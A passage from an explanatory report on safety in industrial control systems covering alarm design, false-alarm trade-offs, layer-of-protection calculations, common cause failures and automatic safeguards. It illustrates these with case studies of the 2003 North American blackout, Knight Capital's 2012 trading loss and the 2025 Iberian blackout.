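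Staff turnover may leave a plant with working hand controls that nobody is confident enough to use. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the Water Resources Center, says that many cities have an ageing workforce and compete for engineering talent. When the people who ran a plant before it had remote controls retire, there may be nobody left who knows how to run it by hand.

A few operators avoid the problem by never connecting their systems. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept such technology out of his wastewater system because he thought keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. His staff presumably get enough practice at manual operation. This choice suits a system that staff can visit often, but it would be much harder for a city with dozens of remote pumps.

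### When many sites fail together

A town with one broken pump can usually call a contractor or borrow staff from its neighbours, but that help becomes scarce when the neighbours have the same problem on the same night. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another time when attacks had affected operations at so many targets at once.

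Suppose one contractor maintains the well controls for 12 towns, each with a water tower that holds a 14-hour supply, and all 12 wells stop at once. If the only technician needs three hours per town, including travel, the first four wells will be running again before their towers empty. The fifth repair ends after 15 hours, so eight towns run dry. Each tower is big enough to cover a single failure, so someone planning for one town at a time would miss the problem. If every town had someone who could start the well by hand, all 12 could be running within a couple of hours.

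According to the FBI and EPA, several victims had similar networks set up by outside companies. This could explain such clusters, because an attacker who found a way into one network could use it on others. Towns would probably call the same companies for repairs. Attackers were also using AI-generated scripts, according to a warning in August 2026. Such scripts could let a few people disrupt more sites in one night, while repairs still need a person at each site.

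Utilities therefore need reserves that would outlast the wait for a contractor in a regional emergency, which may be several times as long as usual. A bigger tower would help but is expensive. It costs far less to label the hand switches, keep a checked copy of the controller's program on site, and train a second person to use both.

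## Alarms as a second line of defence

A wrong setpoint or a stopped pump can go unnoticed on a screen for hours. An alarm gives the operator a second chance to notice it, because a horn or a flashing light attracts attention even when the operator is busy with something else. In most control rooms, the alarm alerts the same operator who missed the problem on the screen, and that operator then has to diagnose and correct it.

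### Who answers the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the sensor, the annunciator (the horn, light or message), the operator and the final element, such as a valve, all work. If the sensor fails 2 percent of the time when needed, the annunciator 1 percent, the operator 10 percent and the valve 2 percent, the chain fails about 14 percent of the time. Even with perfect hardware, it would still fail 10 percent of the time because of the operator.

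Under the simplest rule in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit for an alarm if the person who answers it also made the original mistake. Someone who has sent fuel to tank B believing it is going to tank A may well dismiss a high-level alarm on tank B as a faulty gauge. The rule is deliberately strict. People do catch their own slips, as the Oldsmar employee did in Braithwaite's account, and the group lets a specialist in human reliability argue for some credit, depending on the type of error, the quality of the warning and the time left.

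Operators who fill tanks can often set their own reminder alarms to sound shortly before a transfer should end. The group does not count these as a separate safeguard either, because they depend on the same person who has to stop the transfer. It also warns that operators may come to wait for the alarm, which would then be the first line of defence instead of a backup.

A check by a second person helps less than one might expect. The Process Safety Leadership Group says colleagues may be reluctant to check each other, or may assume that an experienced operator has done the job properly. If the first operator points out which valve to inspect, the checker can confirm that it is closed without noticing it is the wrong valve. Operators who know that a check is coming may also take less care. The check isn't worth much unless the second person identifies the right valve from a separate source.

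### What command alarms and process alarms detect

Process alarms detect more kinds of failure than command alarms, but they miss one kind, shown in the last row of this table for the dosing example.

| What goes wrong | Command alarm on the dose | Process alarm on the pH |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a dose above the limit | Sounds at once | Sounds after the water changes |
| Someone enters a wrong dose within the limit | Silent | Sounds if the pH crosses the threshold |
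| The pump sticks at full speed | Silent | Sounds |
| A delivery of chemical is too strong | Silent | Sounds |
| The pH sensor drifts low and the controller keeps raising the dose | Sounds if the limit also covers the controller's instructions | Silent if it uses the same sensor |

That case is dangerous for a plant that relies on pH alarms alone. The controller responds to a false reading by adding more and more caustic soda, and the alarm, fed by the same sensor, never receives an abnormal value. A dose limit would reveal the problem, provided it applies to the controller's instructions as well as to people's. A second pH sensor would also reveal it.

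Intruders who can disable alarm functions, as some did in the attacks on US controllers, may also silence a process alarm that runs on the plant's ordinary network. An alarm with its own sensor and horn would be much harder for them to reach.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 power failure, distinguishes two kinds of power grid alarm. Status alarms report what a device has done, such as a circuit breaker opening, and limit alarms report a measurement outside its permitted range. Comparing status alarms with command alarms, which report what someone told a device to do, can expose a valve or breaker that has not responded.

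### Where to set the threshold

An alarm that sounds falsely once a day and detects one real event every two years produces about 730 false alarms for each real one, so about 0.14 percent of its alarms are real. If each takes five minutes to check, catching one event takes about 61 hours of work. That is worthwhile if the event is a poisoned water supply. But an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 99.86 percent of the time, and over two years can get used to ignoring them before the real one sounds.

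Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands (2018), in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?*, argue that as the share of false alarms rises from zero towards 50 percent, operators lose confidence in the alarm and their response falls towards zero. The paper gives no measurements, and operators surely go on answering some alarms that are quick to check. Even so, few alarms could keep their false share to 50 percent or less. An alarm for an event that happens every two years would have to sound falsely no more than once in that time.

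Much of this depends on the alarm threshold. In the large tank described earlier, the normal concentration is 100 parts per million (ppm), harm begins at 1,000, and an overdose of 11,100 leaves an intervention window of 51 minutes. In this example, the sensor takes one reading a minute, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 ppm, and a single reading above the threshold sets off the alarm.

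| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Overdose reaches threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ppm | 9 a day | 0.02% | 2.7 minutes |
| 164 ppm | 1 a day | 0.14% | 3.5 minutes |
| 180 ppm | 1 every 3 weeks | 3% | 4.4 minutes |
| 200 ppm | 1 every 6 to 7 years | 77% | 5.5 minutes |

*The shares assume one real overdose every two years.*

Raising the threshold from 164 to 200 ppm loses two minutes out of 51 but eliminates almost all the false alarms. A designer should accept that trade-off, though the benefit would be smaller with real sensors. Air bubbles, dirt and poor calibration produce large errors far more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the last row understates the false alarm rate.

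A high threshold is worse at detecting small errors. If someone sets the dose at 150 ppm and the tank settles there, an alarm at 200 ppm will sound about nine times a day, each time for a single reading, just as it would with a bad sensor. Missing the error matters little in this example, which assumes that 150 ppm is harmless. Where harm begins close to the normal value, there may be no threshold that gives both enough warning and few enough false alarms, and the designer would do better to buy a steadier sensor.

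A short delay can also reduce false alarms. If the alarm at 164 ppm requires two high readings in a row, random errors set it off about once in four years instead of once a day, and the operator loses only a minute. This estimate assumes that each error is independent of the last. A bubble that sits on the sensor for three minutes would still cause a false alarm.

In fuel storage, leaving room for alarms costs money in unused capacity. The Process Safety Leadership Group wants the alarm close to the normal fill level, so the tank holds as much as possible, but far enough above it that a surge or warm weather does not set it off. One company described in the group's guidance timed its emergency drills and chose a standard allowance of ten minutes for each step. In a tank that can safely hold fuel up to 20.4 metres, staff stop filling at 19.2 metres. The first alarm is at 19.6 metres and the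 second, on an independent device, is at 20.0 metres. The 1.2 metres left empty would hold about 540 cubic metres of fuel.

### Alarms based on machine learning

A fixed threshold applies to one reading at a time. A machine-learning detector learns the normal relationships among many readings and raises an alarm when the combination is unusual. It might flag a dose of 150 ppm, acceptable by itself, on a night when the flow has halved and the pH has not moved. Such a detector could fill some of the gaps in the table of command and process alarms, but only if it does not produce more false alarms than the operator can handle.

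Even a false-alarm rate that seems tiny in a test can produce more alarms than control-room operators can manage. A detector that checks the plant once a second and is wrong 0.1 percent of the time during normal operation raises about 86 false alarms a day. To raise only one a week, it could be wrong in only about one of every 600,000 checks. Grouping consecutive alarms into one reduces the count, but how much depends on whether the errors come in bursts.

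Test recordings can also make a detector look more reliable than it would be in a plant, because they usually have to contain far more attacks than a plant would ever have. A detector might flag 80 percent of the moments during an attack and 1 percent of normal moments. On a recording in which attacks take up a tenth of the time, about 90 percent of the moments it flags are during attacks. In a plant that is attacked for one hour every two years, fewer than 0.5 percent of the moments it flags are during attacks. Buyers should therefore ask how many false alarms a detector raised per day of normal operation, and over how many days. The number of days matters even if there were no false alarms. If false alarms occur at random, it takes about three months without one to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one a month.

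A long trial also matters because a detector trained in spring may flag an ordinary autumn change in the river as a fault. If engineers retrain it on recent data, it may learn to accept a slow drift that someone should have corrected. The detector's alarms are also harder to diagnose. A pH alarm shows which measurement is wrong, but a message that the plant looks unusual leaves the operator to find the cause, which uses up part of the intervention window.

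### The layer-of-protection calculation

Engineers use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to estimate how much protection an alarm adds to the other safeguards. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, explains that the analyst then compares the result with a target frequency. If the result is above the target, the gap determines the required probability of failure on demand for a further safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown.

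The cooling-water example from the section on operators' response times works like this. The plant loses cooling water 0.5 times a year. Its design fails to contain the problem 1 time in 100, the operator fails to answer the alarm correctly 1 time in 5, the relief valve fails 7 times in 100, and the escaping material ignites 3 times in 10:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021 fires a year

That is 2.1 fires in 100,000 years. The operator's figure is the most debatable of the five, because an analyst can defend very different numbers. HSE, the British safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. It accepts 1 in 100 at best, where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Fialkowski and colleagues report that the international standard for process safety systems also uses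 1 in 10 for alarm response, but that for people under stress it puts the chance of failure between 1 in 2 and certainty.

| Chance that the operator fails | Basis | Fires in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | HSE's best case | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | HSE's typical case | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | The example | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | The lower figure for people under stress | 5.25 |
| 1 | Too little time to respond | 10.5 |

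If the operator cannot respond in time, the risk is five times that in the original example. If the owner tolerates one fire in 100,000 years and the operator's probability of failure is 0.2, the plant needs one more safeguard that fails slightly less than half the time. Without the operator, that safeguard must fail less than 1 time in 10. HSE treats any instrumented safeguard claimed to fail less than 1 time in 10 as a full safety system, which has to meet a stricter engineering standard. The owner may therefore have a financial reason to be optimistic about the operator.

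The cause of the problem matters as well as its frequency. An operator who does a task every week and gets it wrong 1 time in 100 makes about 0.52 errors a year, almost the same rate as the loss of cooling water. But under the leadership group's simple rule, the analysis can't count an alarm response as a safeguard if it comes from the operator who made the error. With the other safeguards unchanged, these errors would cause about 10.9 fires in 100,000 years, five times as many as the cooling failures, so a plant that analyses only equipment faults would miss most of its risk.

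Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance, a safeguard counts in the calculation only if it can prevent the harm by itself, it is independent of the cause and of the other safeguards, and staff can test it. A high-level alarm fails the first condition if the operator cannot close a valve in time. The group also does not allow the calculation to assume that an alarm on the ordinary control system fails less than 1 time in 10, however good the operator is.

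### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards gives the right combined probability only if the failures are independent. This is rarely true of an operator and an alarm that calls the same operator.

Imagine an operator who notices half of all wrong actions unaided. For the other half there is an alarm, which works 99 percent of the time and which the operator answers correctly 90 percent of the time. The share of wrong actions that get through is:

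0.5 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.0545, or about 5.5 percent

Now let the operator be out of the room 5 percent of the time. Nobody notices the screen then, and nobody answers the alarm, so every wrong action during those periods gets through:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0545 = 0.102, or about 10 percent

A small chance of absence has nearly doubled the failures because it defeats both safeguards at once. Accounting for absence in each safeguard's failure rate separately and then multiplying the two rates would give 8 percent, which is too low. An alarm that never broke down would reduce the overall failure rate only from 10.2 percent to 9.75 percent. But if an unanswered alarm also rang a second person, who was always on call and responded in time to 80 percent of such calls, the rate would fall to about 2.5 percent.

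The 90 percent figure should measure how often operators answer alarms for problems they have already missed, which probably happens when they are tired, busy or mistaken about the state of the plant. If they answer only 60 percent of alarms in those circumstances, about 20 percent of wrong actions get through even with the operator always present. Data from drills would not show this, because operators in drills are alert and expecting something.

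Engineers call a fault that disables several safeguards a common cause failure. Both equipment and people can fail this way. Two independent alarms that each fail 1 time in 100 should both fail only 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each alarm's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply, both fail about 1 time in 900. HSE asks designers to look for shared causes in power supplies, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff, as well as in wiring. It suggests using different technologies for different safeguards, since two identical devices may contain the same design error.

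The Buncefield fuel depot had weak separation of this kind before a tank overflowed there in 2005. JRC's *AcciMap Buncefield*, a diagram of the accident's causes from the European Commission's research centre, notes that safety-related alarms ran on the operational control system. The separate overfill device had a design unsuitable for independent protection, and the company that installed and maintained it did not understand this. The tank therefore had much less protection against a spill from a stuck gauge than its gauge, alarms and last-resort switch suggested.

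Complete separation is expensive, so the Process Safety Leadership Group allows some sharing. It permits credit for at most two functions in the same control system, and only if they have separate sensors and final elements, because operating experience shows that these parts fail most. It also asks for a written procedure for operators to follow if the screen goes blank or freezes.

### Too many alarms

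Even independent, well-chosen alarms can overwhelm operators when many sound together. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven on 24 July 1994, 275 alarms sounded in 11 minutes. At ISA-18.2's maximum of 12 alarms an hour, one operator would have needed about 23 hours to deal with them.

The number of alarms was only part of the problem. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator HSE lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and screens that gave no overview of the process. HSE also says that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the system would still have shown them the wrong valve position. HSE concludes that the flood of alarms made their response less effective, though it is hard to say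 by how much.

ISA-18.2 sets targets for alarm rates, which a plant should calculate from at least 30 days of data. exida gives these figures for each operator:

| Measure | Very likely acceptable | Most that is manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | About 150 | About 300 |
| Alarms per hour | About 6 | About 12 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | About 2 |

The standard also recommends that fewer than 1 percent of ten-minute periods contain more than 10 alarms, a rate that engineers call an alarm flood. It recommends giving high priority to no more than 5 percent of alarms, since the label doesn't help anyone choose between alarms when half of them have it.

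These targets describe a typical month better than a short emergency. Thirty days contain 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a plant can spend about seven hours a month in flood and still meet the 1 percent target. The 11 minutes at Milford Haven would have fallen within two or three of these periods and added about nine alarms to the month's daily average. A refinery could therefore have met every target in a month when it had an explosion. Plants need to review their worst periods separately and rehearse how to respond to them.

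Fialkowski and colleagues suggest that it may be wrong to credit any alarm response in the safety calculation if an operator averages more than 12 alarms an hour or spends more than 5 percent of the time in flood, or if the plant does not measure its alarms. Without that credit, the cooling-water example would have the fivefold increase in fires, even though every alarm was in working order. Fialkowski and colleagues make a partial exception for alarms with their own display, such as a light outside a room that may contain toxic gas, because operators can respond to these without searching a crowded screen. They think well-designed ones may fail as little as 1 time in 100.

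Plants can remove many alarms without losing information. HSE advises recording minor engineering faults in a log instead of sounding an alarm. When a reading passes a second, more serious threshold, the system can hide the alarm for the first. It can also group related alarms and show which one came first, or suppress those from equipment that is out of service. A deadband keeps an alarm on until the reading falls some way below the threshold, which stops the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly.

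The best figure for the effect of such changes comes from a 2008 study that exida cites, in which delays and other configuration changes cut the number of alarms per ten minutes by 45 to 90 percent. exida says that many control rooms receive about ten alarms every ten minutes. A 45 percent cut would leave between five and six, which is still far too many, and a 90 percent cut would leave one. The study was presented at a conference for users of one supplier's equipment. It counted alarms and does not show that operators caught more faults afterwards, although with fewer distractions they very plausibly would.

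Suppressing alarms has its own risk, because operators may miss an important one. Many systems let operators "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a set time, such as 30 minutes. exida recommends that plants control who may do this and for which alarms, and keep a list of every alarm that is out of service. Maple Plain's disabled alarms in July 2026 show why someone should check that list. Messages also fail as warnings when staff do not recognise them as such, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

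### The alarm system that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off tens of millions of people. For most of the two hours before it spread, the alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy was dead, and its operators did not know. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon:

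| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives; the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP calls about a line that briefly tripped; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled alarm program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips after touching a tree |
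| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | The failure begins to cascade |

FirstEnergy's backup server could protect against a hardware failure in the main server, but this fault was in the software. The automatic transfer moved the faulty program to the backup intact, and thirteen minutes later the backup had failed too. A backup offers little protection against a software fault if it runs the same software.

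The rest of the control system mostly kept working. It still collected accurate measurements and could operate the grid, although at times the screens may have taken up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. If the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays by hand or telephoned their neighbours for readings. The task force concedes that manual scanning would have been slow and difficult. But in its simulations, the grid could still have withstood any of more than 800 single failures just before the first line tripped at 15:05, 51 minutes after the last alarm.

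The operators had other clues. AEP, the regional grid coordinator and a nuclear plant all called about possible line trips or overloads. After AEP's first call, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant because his own system showed nothing. A lack of alarms is good evidence that nothing has happened when the alarm system is working, but his had failed. Pens on the control room's paper charts also drew flat lines while the servers were down, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

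The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided an independent check. It received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but its staff missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO's program for estimating the state of the grid was also out of action for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the automatic trigger to fix a fault, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. MISO's trouble had nothing to do with FirstEnergy's software, so this was not a common cause failure. Both monitoring systems happened to be impaired on the same afternoon, and neither organisation knew about the other's problem.

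Sources differ slightly on how long the operators were unaware. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, states that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm failure. By the task force's times, 88 minutes passed between the last alarm and the call to the computer staff. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but he may have written it later. By either count, all three lines were out by the end of that period, and about 25 minutes at most remained before the cascade. The computer staff considered a full restart of the system, which turned out to be the only cure, but decided against it because the operators would have had even less information while it ran.

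An alarm system can raise an alarm about its own failure, as the task force points out, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. A common solution is a "heartbeat", a regular signal from the alarm program to a separate device, which sounds if the signal stops. Without one, a fault can stay hidden until the next test. For a device that breaks down at random, and rarely compared with how often staff test it, the chance that it is dead when needed is roughly:

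failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

An alarm that breaks once in ten years is broken about 5 percent of the time if it is tested yearly, and 0.4 percent of the time if it is tested monthly. To be available 99 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, it would need a test about every ten weeks. If a heartbeat signal reveals the fault within a minute and the repair takes eight hours, the alarm is broken less than 0.01 percent of the time.

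Those figures assume that the test can detect the fault. When FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, the diagnostic checks found every expected process running, including the alarm program, which was still stuck. The staff believed they had fixed the problem. A heartbeat from the alarm program might also have missed the fault if it confirmed only that the program was active. A better test feeds in an abnormal value at the sensor end and waits for the operator to report the alarm. The computer staff could have made a similar check by telephone, but they did not ask the control room whether its alarms were working.

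## Protection when actions are too fast for people

Even a prompt alarm depends on a person to respond. In the small tank from the earlier example, a dose command of 11,100 parts per million (ppm) makes the water harmful in 51 seconds, so an operator who needs 10 minutes to respond cannot prevent it. A plant with such a short intervention window needs a device that acts automatically, or one that slows the action enough for a person to intervene.

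The calculations below use the same tank. Water takes 10 minutes to pass through it. The normal dose is 100 ppm, and harm begins at 1,000 ppm.

### Limits on the command

A hard limit checks each new instruction against a permitted range before the equipment acts on it. If the limit is 200 ppm, the controller rejects an instruction for 11,100 ppm and the dose stays at 100 ppm. Some systems instead reduce an excessive value to the highest permitted one, which would double the dose to 200 ppm. That dose is harmless here, but rejection is usually better because nobody requested the change to 200 ppm.

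Like a command alarm, a limit does not catch wrong values inside the permitted range or faults in the pump. An intruder who sends instructions straight to the programmable logic controller (PLC) also bypasses a limit that exists only in the operator's screen software. A limit that depends on the present value still allows a large change made in several steps. If the rule allows any setpoint up to twice the old one, seven doublings take the dose from 100 to 12,800 ppm.

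### Limits on the rate of change

A rate limit accepts the new target but makes the equipment approach it slowly. Suppose the dose can rise by no more than 10 ppm a minute. It would then take more than 18 hours to reach 11,100. While it rises, the concentration in a tank with residence time T is:

C(t) = 100 + r × (t − T × (1 − e^(−t/T)))

Here r is the permitted rise per minute.

| | Small tank, no rate limit | Small tank, 10 ppm a minute | Large tank, no rate limit | Large tank, 10 ppm a minute |
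|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process alarm, at 200 ppm | 5.5 seconds | 18 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 1 h 53 min |
| Harm, at 1,000 ppm | 51 seconds | 1 h 40 min | 51 minutes | 6 h 2 min |
| Time left after the alarm | 46 seconds | 1 h 22 min | 46 minutes | 4 h 9 min |

With the rate limit, an operator who needs 10 minutes can protect even the small tank. But the limit only delays the harm, which still happens if nobody intervenes in time.

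The limit should normally apply only to increases. If it also slows reductions, the dose stays high for hours after the operator restores the setpoint, and the large tank's intervention window shrinks from about six hours to 4 hours 40 minutes.

Some power grids limit how fast generators may change their output. Denmark allows changes of between 1 and 20 percent of a plant's capacity per minute, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. Great Britain also sets limits, but Spain had no uniform limit at the time of its 2025 blackout.

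### A compulsory delay

A compulsory delay holds a command for a fixed time before the equipment carries it out. If the plant holds every large dose change for 15 minutes and a command alarm sounds at the start of the delay, the operator of the small tank has 15 minutes 51 seconds to intervene instead of 51 seconds.

Without the alarm, the delay is much less effective. In the earlier model of periodic checks, an operator who looks at the screen every 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to respond would catch the pending command only about 20 percent of the time.

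Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. A command for a dose of 11,100 ppm should lapse unless a second person approves it. If it goes ahead by default after the 15 minutes, there is no protection when the control room is empty.

### Automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown responds to the physical process, as a process alarm does, so it can catch faults that a command limit misses. Suppose it stops the dosing when the tank reaches 300 ppm, which happens 11 seconds after the 11,100 command. If the sensor and pump together take another five seconds to respond, dosing stops at about 390 ppm. If they take more than 40 seconds, the water is already harmful by the time dosing stops. Engineers therefore have to measure the shutdown's response time, as they would an operator's.

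The shutdown must stop a stuck pump by cutting the pump's power or closing a valve, because the pump no longer responds to the PLC. Like the pH alarm, the shutdown needs a sensor that the controller does not use.

Shutdown works only if the process has a safe state. A town can tolerate water without caustic soda for a while, but stopping a chlorine pump replaces the danger of too much chlorine with the danger of undisinfected water, unless the water also stops flowing to customers.

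### Physical limits

If the pump can deliver only twice the normal dose of 100 ppm, a command for 11,100 ppm produces 200 ppm at most. This protection needs no sensor or software, and an intruder on the network cannot remove it.

The protection depends on the flow of water. If the flow falls to a tenth of normal and the pump keeps running at full speed, the dose rises to 2,000 ppm. Water also takes ten times as long to pass through the tank, so the small tank reaches 1,000 ppm after about 64 minutes. That leaves time for an operator to act, but a pump that looked safe by itself now needs an alarm. The protection can also be lost during maintenance if staff fit a larger spare pump or order a stronger solution without checking why the limit was set.

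### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. In late July the firm installed new code on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg after the move. When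 new orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. From 212 customer orders it produced more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

People had a good chance to prevent this before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, each mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had 89 minutes to investigate before trading began at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Although the e-mails contained the right information, they weren't alarms because no one had the job of responding to them.

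After 9:30, operators had much less time to act. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so an operator who took 10 minutes to respond would have allowed a loss of roughly $100 million. Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to see where they came from.

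Technicians then looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is often a sensible first step after a recent update. But those servers had been working correctly, and without the new code they began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC did not state in its order when this happened, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss the removal caused. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, but Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

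One of Knight's limits blocked orders priced more than 9.5 percent away from the market, but it did not cover these 212 orders and would not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices. Another set a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but Knight's systems did not enforce it automatically.

A rough calculation suggests that an automatic stop, even one set at $100 million, would have prevented most of Knight's losses. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales, so its position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a $2 million limit would have stopped trading in about a second, and a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to the position, the higher limit would have kept them to about $7 million. The position may not have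 grown steadily, so the actual times could have been different. The lower limit might also have caused needless stops, because legitimate trades used the same account.

The SEC also suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, which would have detected the fault directly. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks, according to an SEC press release (2013).

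### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without power. The immediate problem was high voltage. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, and grid operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work.

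The generator trip times below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Most of the other details come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), which summarises the panel's 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth, mainly within Iberia |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second swing, between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
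| 12:22 | Voltages begin to rise; operators start to reconnect reactors |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
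| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Operators were able to act during the 29 minutes before 12:32. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, they connected more lines and cut exports to damp the swings. They also disconnected reactors because the swings had pulled the voltage down. These steps countered the swings but tended to raise the voltage.

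The operators also called for another gas-fired power station in the south to help control the voltage. The quickest one available needed an hour and a half to start. To have it ready by 12:33, they would have had to order it at about 11:03, an hour before the first large swing. Shortly after 11:00, rising voltage had tripped transformers that supply the railway at two substations. Red Eléctrica later called these trips a possible prelude. Even if the operators had treated them as a warning and called the plant at 11:09, it would have been ready about six minutes too late. EPRI asks why the operators did not start hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to damp such swings.

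Whether the operators made things worse is disputed. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, simulated the grid without the line and reactor switching of the last half hour. At one southern substation, the amount of generation the grid could lose before the voltage went out of control rose from 1,268 MW to 2,964 MW. The three trips in the table add up to 2,010 MW, so on these figures the grid might have survived them. But undoing the switching would also have undone the measures that damped the swings. The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned Rouco's work and paid for EPRI's review, and they have an interest in who is blamed.

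Red Eléctrica has an interest too. It insists that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). UKERC, a British research centre, agrees in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) that the planned response to the swings worsened the high voltage, but also criticises Spain's rules and the performance of some power stations.

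From 12:32 the operators had almost no useful time. About 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to switch the rest by hand, and ENTSO-E found that they could not do so in time. The first trip came 57 seconds after the fast rise began, and Iberia began to fall out of step 22 seconds later. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* on the Spanish blog gruizlegal (2026). Europe's official incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

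Many of the plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and made further trips more likely. In a simple model, every megawatt lost causes another k megawatts to trip. If k is below 1, an initial loss of 355 MW grows to a total of 355 / (1 − k) MW, which is 710 MW when k is 0.5 and 3,550 MW when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit in the model. The actual successive losses of 355, 727 and 928 MW fit a k above 1 because they kept increasing, although investigators still don't know why some of the plants disconnected.

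Automatic reactors could have slowed this growth, and the expert panel recommends them. France already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched in quick succession, faster than control room staff could have made a sensible decision about each one. The switching helped prevent a collapse.

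### Objections and replies

Automatic devices can shut down equipment that is working properly. If a faulty sensor stops production every few weeks, the plant's operators will be tempted to disconnect the shutdown. The usual remedy is to combine several sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real overdose and a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a false one at any check.

| What triggers the shutdown | Chance of missing a real overdose | Chance of a false shutdown at each check |
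|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Two-out-of-three voting is better than a single sensor on both counts. The figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, which they won't if the same dirty water fouls all three.

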